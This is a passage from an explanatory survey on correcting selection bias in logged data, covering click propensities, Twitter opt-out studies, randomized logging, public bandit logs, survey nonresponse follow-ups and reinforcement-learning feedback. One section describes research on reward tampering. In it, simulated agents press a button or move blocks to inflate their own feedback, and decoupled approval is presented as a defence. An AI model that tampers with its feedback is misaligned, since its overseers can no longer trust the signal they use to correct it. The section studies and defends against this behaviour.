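Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation*, pursued this last explanation. Among Baidu sessions with any clicks, about two thirds had one click, a third had two, and only 1.2 percent had more. A user who finds a good answer usually stops, leaving other relevant results without a click. Yu and colleagues therefore add a third factor to the usual model:

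P(click) = P(noticed) × P(relevant) × P(the list gets any click)

They divide by the first and last factors, which reduces the influence of lists with many good results, where a missing click says little.

The test covered 485,342 sessions and measured the top ten results on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking by the experts' ratings. Raw clicks scored 0.495, weighting by position alone 0.493, and the new method 0.502. The result supports Hager and colleagues on position weights and suggests that a richer model of users can help, though the gain was only about 1.5 percent. According to *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026), most existing methods still combine all the effects of user behaviour into a single propensity.

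### Twitter users who opted out

*Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) reports four within-study comparisons on Twitter, each with millions of users. The log contained every outcome, and the selection was in who received the treatment, so the comparisons test action weights rather than recording weights.

The treatments were personalized phone notifications, personalized emails, the algorithmic timeline and a filter that hides low-quality notifications. Twitter had randomly assigned some users to a control group that never got the feature. The others got it by default but could switch it off, and between 1 and 10 percent did. The experiment gives the effect on those who kept the feature:

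effect = (average of everyone offered it − average of the control group) / share who kept it

For the estimate without randomization, the researchers ignored the control group and compared users who kept the feature with those who switched it off. They estimated the effect using the plain difference, matching, regression and weighting. Regression and weighting adjusted for 12 user characteristics, including the account's age, its number of followers and several privacy settings. In the weighting method, each user who switched the feature off got a weight of e / (1 − e), where e is the probability that a user with similar characteristics would keep it. The weight is 19 when e is 95 percent.

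In the experiments, personalized notifications, emails and timelines all increased the time people spent on the site. The four other methods all estimated a decrease in each case. For the quality filter, the outcome was how often users blocked strangers who mentioned them. The four methods' estimates were in the right direction but 2.5 to 5 times too large.

Comparing users who keep a feature with users who switch it off can give an estimated effect with the wrong sign. In an invented example, 95 of 100 users keep a feature that raises their daily use from 10 minutes to 12. The other five are enthusiasts who switch it off and spend 40 minutes on the site either way. The users offered the feature average 13.4 minutes and the control group 11.5, and dividing the difference by 0.95 gives the correct effect of 2 minutes. But those who kept the feature spend 28 minutes less than those who switched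 it off. Weights can correct this comparison only if the log contains data that identify the enthusiasts.

A standard check showed little sign of a problem, since after weighting the two groups were similar on nearly all of the 12 features, within a commonly accepted limit. They must still have differed in some other way. Milli and colleagues suggest that those who opted out may have been heavy users for other reasons, or may have preferred the site without personalization. They see this as a general difficulty, because sites offer such choices partly on the grounds that nobody can model users' preferences well, and an analysis without randomization needs such a model.

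*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that randomized experiments rest on assumptions too. In the timeline comparison, for instance, the researchers kept only users who visited during the period and did not switch timelines. If the algorithm affected who visited or switched, this filter could have biased the experimental result as well. The notification and email comparisons had no such filter and still gave the wrong sign.

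The design closely followed earlier work on advertising at Facebook. Milli and colleagues cite that work and *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Moakler, 2022) as evidence that methods without randomization are unreliable for online advertising too. Outsiders would find such comparisons hard to repeat. To get access to the data, Gordon and Zettelmeyer became part-time Facebook employees for three hours a week.

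### Does it matter who made the selection?

These cases suggest that weighting should work well when a system made the selection by a known rule, and badly when people selected themselves for reasons nobody recorded. The Twitter results fit the prediction about self-selection. The evidence that weighting works under a known rule is mostly theory and simulation, because none of the real logs above included exact propensities.

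The Yahoo! songs are a partial counterexample. Listeners decided what to rate, and their reasons were not in the log, yet weighting halved the squared error. This worked because 2,700 random ratings showed how much the log underrepresented low ratings. Similarly, in the simulated chatbot ratings, using rough outside knowledge of response rates usually removed more of the error than reweighting by topic did.

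Having a system make the selection does not guarantee that a correction will work either. Baidu's software arranged the results, but the log did not include its scores. Advertising systems also help to decide who sees an advertisement, and Schnabel and colleagues note that these systems favour people predicted to be interested. In medicine, by contrast, people usually choose the treatments, and Milli and colleagues cite reviews in which estimates without randomization came remarkably close to those from trials. This may be because hospital records contain more of the reasons for a choice than a Twitter profile does.

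Whether a correction works therefore seems to depend less on who made the selection than on whether the analyst can measure what drove it, from the log or from a small random sample. However, the evidence for this is limited. Much of the favourable evidence comes from the same two datasets, one from a music service in 2006 and the other from a mock shop with 290 workers. The studies also measured success differently, and on the Yahoo! songs the choice of measure alone could turn a large improvement into none.

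## How can decisions be logged so that less correction is needed?

Analysts often have to estimate propensities that the developer could have set or recorded at the time of each decision. For example, a film site can choose a few recommendations at random and record their probabilities, and it can ask some of the viewers who left no rating what they thought of the film. Analysts will still need to weight the data, but with less guesswork.

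### Randomizing a small share of decisions

A developer can let the usual policy make most decisions and choose the rest at random. If a share ε of decisions is random and there are K actions, then

propensity of the usual choice = 1 − ε + ε/K

propensity of any other action = ε/K

With two actions and ε at 10 percent, the system chooses the higher-ranked action with 95 percent probability and the other with 5 percent. Every action now has a known propensity above zero, so the developer can use action weights to evaluate untried policies. The system should save the probability when it makes each decision, because it may be impossible to reconstruct after the model has changed.

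The number of random decisions needed depends on the difference the developer wants to detect. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between success rates p₁ and p₂, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, a standard formula is:

n for each action = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If action A succeeds 60 percent of the time and action B succeeds 50 percent of the time, detecting the difference takes about 385 random decisions per action, or 770 in all. If 1 percent of decisions are random, the system will collect that many in 77,000 decisions. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many.

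Clicks are much rarer than successes in this example, so they need larger samples. *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020) reports a seven-day experiment on ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion site. In its largest campaign, users clicked on 0.35 percent of random recommendations and 0.50 percent of those from a learning algorithm. Telling these rates apart takes about 29,500 recommendations of each kind. If 1 percent of recommendations were random and the rest came from the algorithm, the site would lose about 0.3 percent of its clicks.

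Comparing single items is harder. The campaign had 80 items, so collecting 29,500 random displays of each would take about 2.4 million in total, but the experiment produced 1.4 million.

### Public logs with known probabilities

Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, released what they describe as the first public log of this kind with accurate propensities. It covers 103 million banner ads from Criteo. The system scored each candidate product and drew products at random in proportion to their scores. If three products score 6, 3 and 1, the chance that the first takes slot one and the second takes slot two is 6/10 × 3/4, or 45 percent. Promising products still appear more often, which limits the loss from choosing at random.

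| Log | What the system randomized | Size | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteo | Products in advertising banners | 103 million banners | Only one policy |
| Open Bandit | Fashion items, under two policies | 26 million recommendations | No user identities |
| KuaiRand | Videos inserted into a feed | 1.2 million random videos, plus 322 million ordinary recommendations | Probability of insertion kept secret |

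Open Bandit contains logs from two policies run on the same site, so researchers can estimate one policy's click rate from the other's log and compare the estimate with the actual rate.

Estimates can be imprecise even when the propensities are known. For Criteo's banners with one product, the estimated click rate of the logging policy was 0.536 percent, give or take 0.001. For a policy that chose products uniformly at random, it was 0.48 percent, give or take 0.06, although the estimate drew on about 21 million logged banners. For banners with six products, the propensities multiply and the average inverse propensity is 3.5 billion, so Lefortier and colleagues evaluated only banners with one product.

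Even a randomized log can have selection effects. For *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022), the video app Kuaishou sometimes replaced a recommended video with one drawn at random from a pool of 7,583. *KuaiRand* started with over 200,000 users but kept only the 27,285 who had seen at least ten of these randomly chosen videos, so people who rarely open the app are probably underrepresented.

### Logs without probabilities

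Many older logs contain no propensities, often because the system always showed the item it rated highest. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (Strehl, Langford and Kakade, 2010) offers a partial solution. If a site shows every visitor advertisement A on Monday and B on Tuesday, and similar people visit on both days, the log resembles one in which the site chose between A and B at random for each visitor. The researchers therefore estimated propensities from how often each advertisement had appeared on each page. To avoid huge weights, they raised every estimate below a fixed floor to that floor.

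In a test on a month of real advertising data, the method was used to estimate the click rate for choosing at random among the advertisements seen on each page. The estimate was 1.11 percent with a floor of 5 percent and 1.54 percent with a floor of 1 percent. The policy was the same, so the difference came entirely from the floor, which the analyst had to choose. The method also fails if visitors differ between days.

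Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IPS*, explain that in large advertising systems, auctions, filters and business rules alter a ranking model's choices before anyone sees them, so the probability of showing a given advertisement is typically neither logged nor well defined. Instead of relying on that probability, they predict clicks with a model and estimate how many of a new policy's choices have little support in the log. If that share is high, they recommend a live experiment. Developers can avoid some of this trouble by randomizing late in the process, as Criteo did when it chose products at random after winning the advertising space.

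### An entry for every dropped episode

The system that tried action B can write a short entry before each attempt starts, so that a crash doesn't leave the attempt unrecorded. The entry must include the situation, the action and its propensity. If the outcome is missing, the system must later add the reason. The entries take up little space, but somebody has to define the possible reasons and check that the system assigns them correctly.

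These entries show the recording propensity for each action in each situation. That isn't enough if recording also depends on the outcome, as it did in B's log, but the reasons given in the entries may supply the missing information. If the entries for B's 375 missing attempts all give a computer crash as the reason, and tests show that only failed attempts crash the computer, the analyst can count them as failures and get the correct 50 percent. For longer episodes, the dropout weights of Wang and colleagues require the log to show when each episode broke off.

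Developers can even discard records based on their outcome, as long as they choose which ones at random and save the rate. Criteo's log contains every banner that got a click but only a random 10 percent of the others. Without a correction, the estimated click rate for banners with one product would be about 5 percent, almost ten times too high. Giving each unclicked banner a weight of 10 corrects the estimate.

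Surveys have long kept such entries. *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey* (Tom Smith, 2006) gives the status of each address in a large American survey after about ten weeks. Interviewers had completed 2,162 interviews, and 1,440 addresses were vacant or otherwise ineligible. Counting those addresses as nonrespondents would have lowered the response rate from 47 percent to 36.

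Cursor now counts invalid tool calls as failures in model training, but it could have found the problem earlier by recording how many attempts it discarded for each reason.

### Asking some of the silent users

In 1946, Hansen and Hurwitz, in *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys*, proposed following up a random sample of the people who hadn't answered a survey. The same method works for ratings. Suppose 50 of a chatbot's 1,000 users leave a rating, and 20 of them are satisfied. The developer picks 95 of the other 950 at random and asks for their opinion. All 95 answer, and 76 are satisfied. Each of them stands for ten silent users, so the estimate is

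(20 + 10 × 76) / 1,000 = 78 percent

The ratings alone gave an estimate of 40 percent. The new estimate has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, mostly because 95 people represent 950.

The follow-up also shows how likely each group was to rate. Of about 780 satisfied users, 20 rated (2.6 percent), compared with 30 of the 220 dissatisfied users (14 percent). The developer can use these rates to weight later ratings until users' rating behaviour changes. Morandi and Viswanathan had to guess such rates in their chatbot simulation.

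Now suppose that only 38 of the 95 answer, and 34 of these are satisfied. If the developer assumes that they represent all the silent users, each stands for 25 people and the estimate is 87 percent, which is 9 points too high. *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs* notes that this kind of adjustment assumes the answers are missing at random. Without that assumption, the other 57 could all be satisfied or all be dissatisfied, so the true figure could be anywhere from 36 to 93 percent, even before allowing for chance. The width of this range is

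share of users who were silent × share of those approached who don't answer

or 95 percent × 60 percent = 57 points. If 91 percent answered, the width would be less than 9 points. It is therefore better to approach a few people persistently than to send everyone one more reminder.

*Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response in a Mail Survey* (Herbert Smith, 2009) describes a follow-up that reached this level. A postal survey of American nurses had response rates of 27 percent in California and 39 percent in Pennsylvania. The researchers then offered money and a shorter questionnaire to 1,300 nurses who had not replied, and 91 percent answered. In California, men made up 6.0 percent of the original respondents and 10.6 percent of the follow-up respondents, so the original survey had underestimated their share. But both groups gave their hospitals the same average rating. For that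 question, the follow-up only added noise and made the total error about four times as large, though nobody could have known this in advance.

Other surveys have had less success. Tom Smith mentions two in which only 40 percent of the follow-up sample responded. The method is still in use, partly because it saves money. Mather, Boulet and Brennan (2024) explain in *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys* that the Canadian Social Survey has tried limiting its telephone follow-up to a random sample.

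### Feedback on actions the learner did not take

A learner's actions can affect the feedback it gets. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) consider an agent that can press a button to raise its score. In ordinary training the agent gets feedback on the action it has just taken, so pressing the button looks like a good action.

Decoupled approval draws two actions independently from the agent's policy. The agent carries out one of them, a supervisor judges the other, and training uses the judgement only for the action that the supervisor judged. If tampering changes all judgements equally, then

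recorded feedback on action k = approval of k + change caused by the action taken

Suppose the supervisor gives useful work a score of 1 and pressing the button a score of 0, but a press adds 10 to whatever score the supervisor enters. The agent chooses each action half the time. In ordinary training, work scores 1 and the button scores 10. With decoupling, half of the judgements of each action get the extra 10, so work averages 6 and the button averages 5, which keeps the 1-point lead the supervisor gave work.

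The same reasoning applies to lost feedback, although the researchers did not test this case. If a press deleted the judgement instead of raising it, half of each action's judgements would disappear, and the rest would still favour work.

They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where the distance between two blocks stored the feedback, so the agent could change the feedback by moving a block. An agent trained on rewards in the standard way tampered with the feedback in 78 percent of episodes. Agents trained on approval of their own actions did so in 18 or 26 percent, depending on the algorithm, and decoupling reduced these figures to 6 and 12 percent. An agent whose training feedback didn't pass through the blocks also disturbed them in 6 percent of episodes.

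The main drawback is that the supervisor has to predict the consequences of an action that nobody took. The experiments avoided this by using a network trained on the true rewards as the supervisor. The guarantee also fails if taking an action can raise approval of that action but not of others.

### Time limits as interruptions

Robots and simulated agents often practise in episodes of fixed length. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a learner should not treat the time limit as the end of the task if the task would really have continued. When an episode stops, the target for its last step should be

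r, if the environment ended the episode, as when a robot falls

r + γ × estimated value of the last state, if a time limit cut it short

For example, if a robot earns 1 point per step indefinitely and the discount factor is 0.99, every state has a true value of 100. If the learner treats a time limit as the end of the task, its target for the last step before the limit is 1. Adding the discounted value of the next state corrects the target to 1 + 0.99 × 100, or 100.

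The developer only has to save the last state and the reason the episode stopped. With this change, the simulated one-legged hopper trained on episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. If the time limit is part of the task, the learner's input should instead include the time left. A hopper trained this way learned to leap forward just before the end to gain distance.

The correction works for any outside interruption, but it needs a good estimate of the last state's value. If a hospital discharges patients because they improved in ways the log doesn't show, the estimate will be biased because it will come from the sicker patients who stayed.

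### Harm and privacy

Random decisions can be unacceptable in medicine or justice. If A and B were treatments, giving B to 385 patients would mean about 39 fewer recoveries than giving them A. A hospital can randomize between treatments that doctors consider equally good, but it will learn little about other cases. A court cannot reasonably release defendants at random to improve its data, though it may already assign them to judges at random.

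Doctors' choices also rarely come with known probabilities. *Offline Evaluation of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, by Mandel, Liu and colleagues, proposes a method that doesn't need those probabilities. The method sorts logged outcomes into a queue for each action in each state. When a learning algorithm picks an action, it receives the next outcome from the matching queue. The simulation ends when the algorithm reaches an empty queue, which can happen early if there are many actions.

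More complete records can conflict with privacy. Open Bandit disguises users' features and omits their identities, which protects the users but prevents researchers from following one person's choices over time. The people in KuaiRand did not know that some of their videos were chosen at random. Entries for dropped episodes may include people who declined to share their data. A company could instead keep only daily counts for each action and reason, but nobody could later break those counts down by a feature the company hadn't recorded.

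Follow-up surveys require a way to contact silent users, which an anonymous service may not have. Such a service can instead show a question after randomly chosen answers, but this will miss people who have already left.
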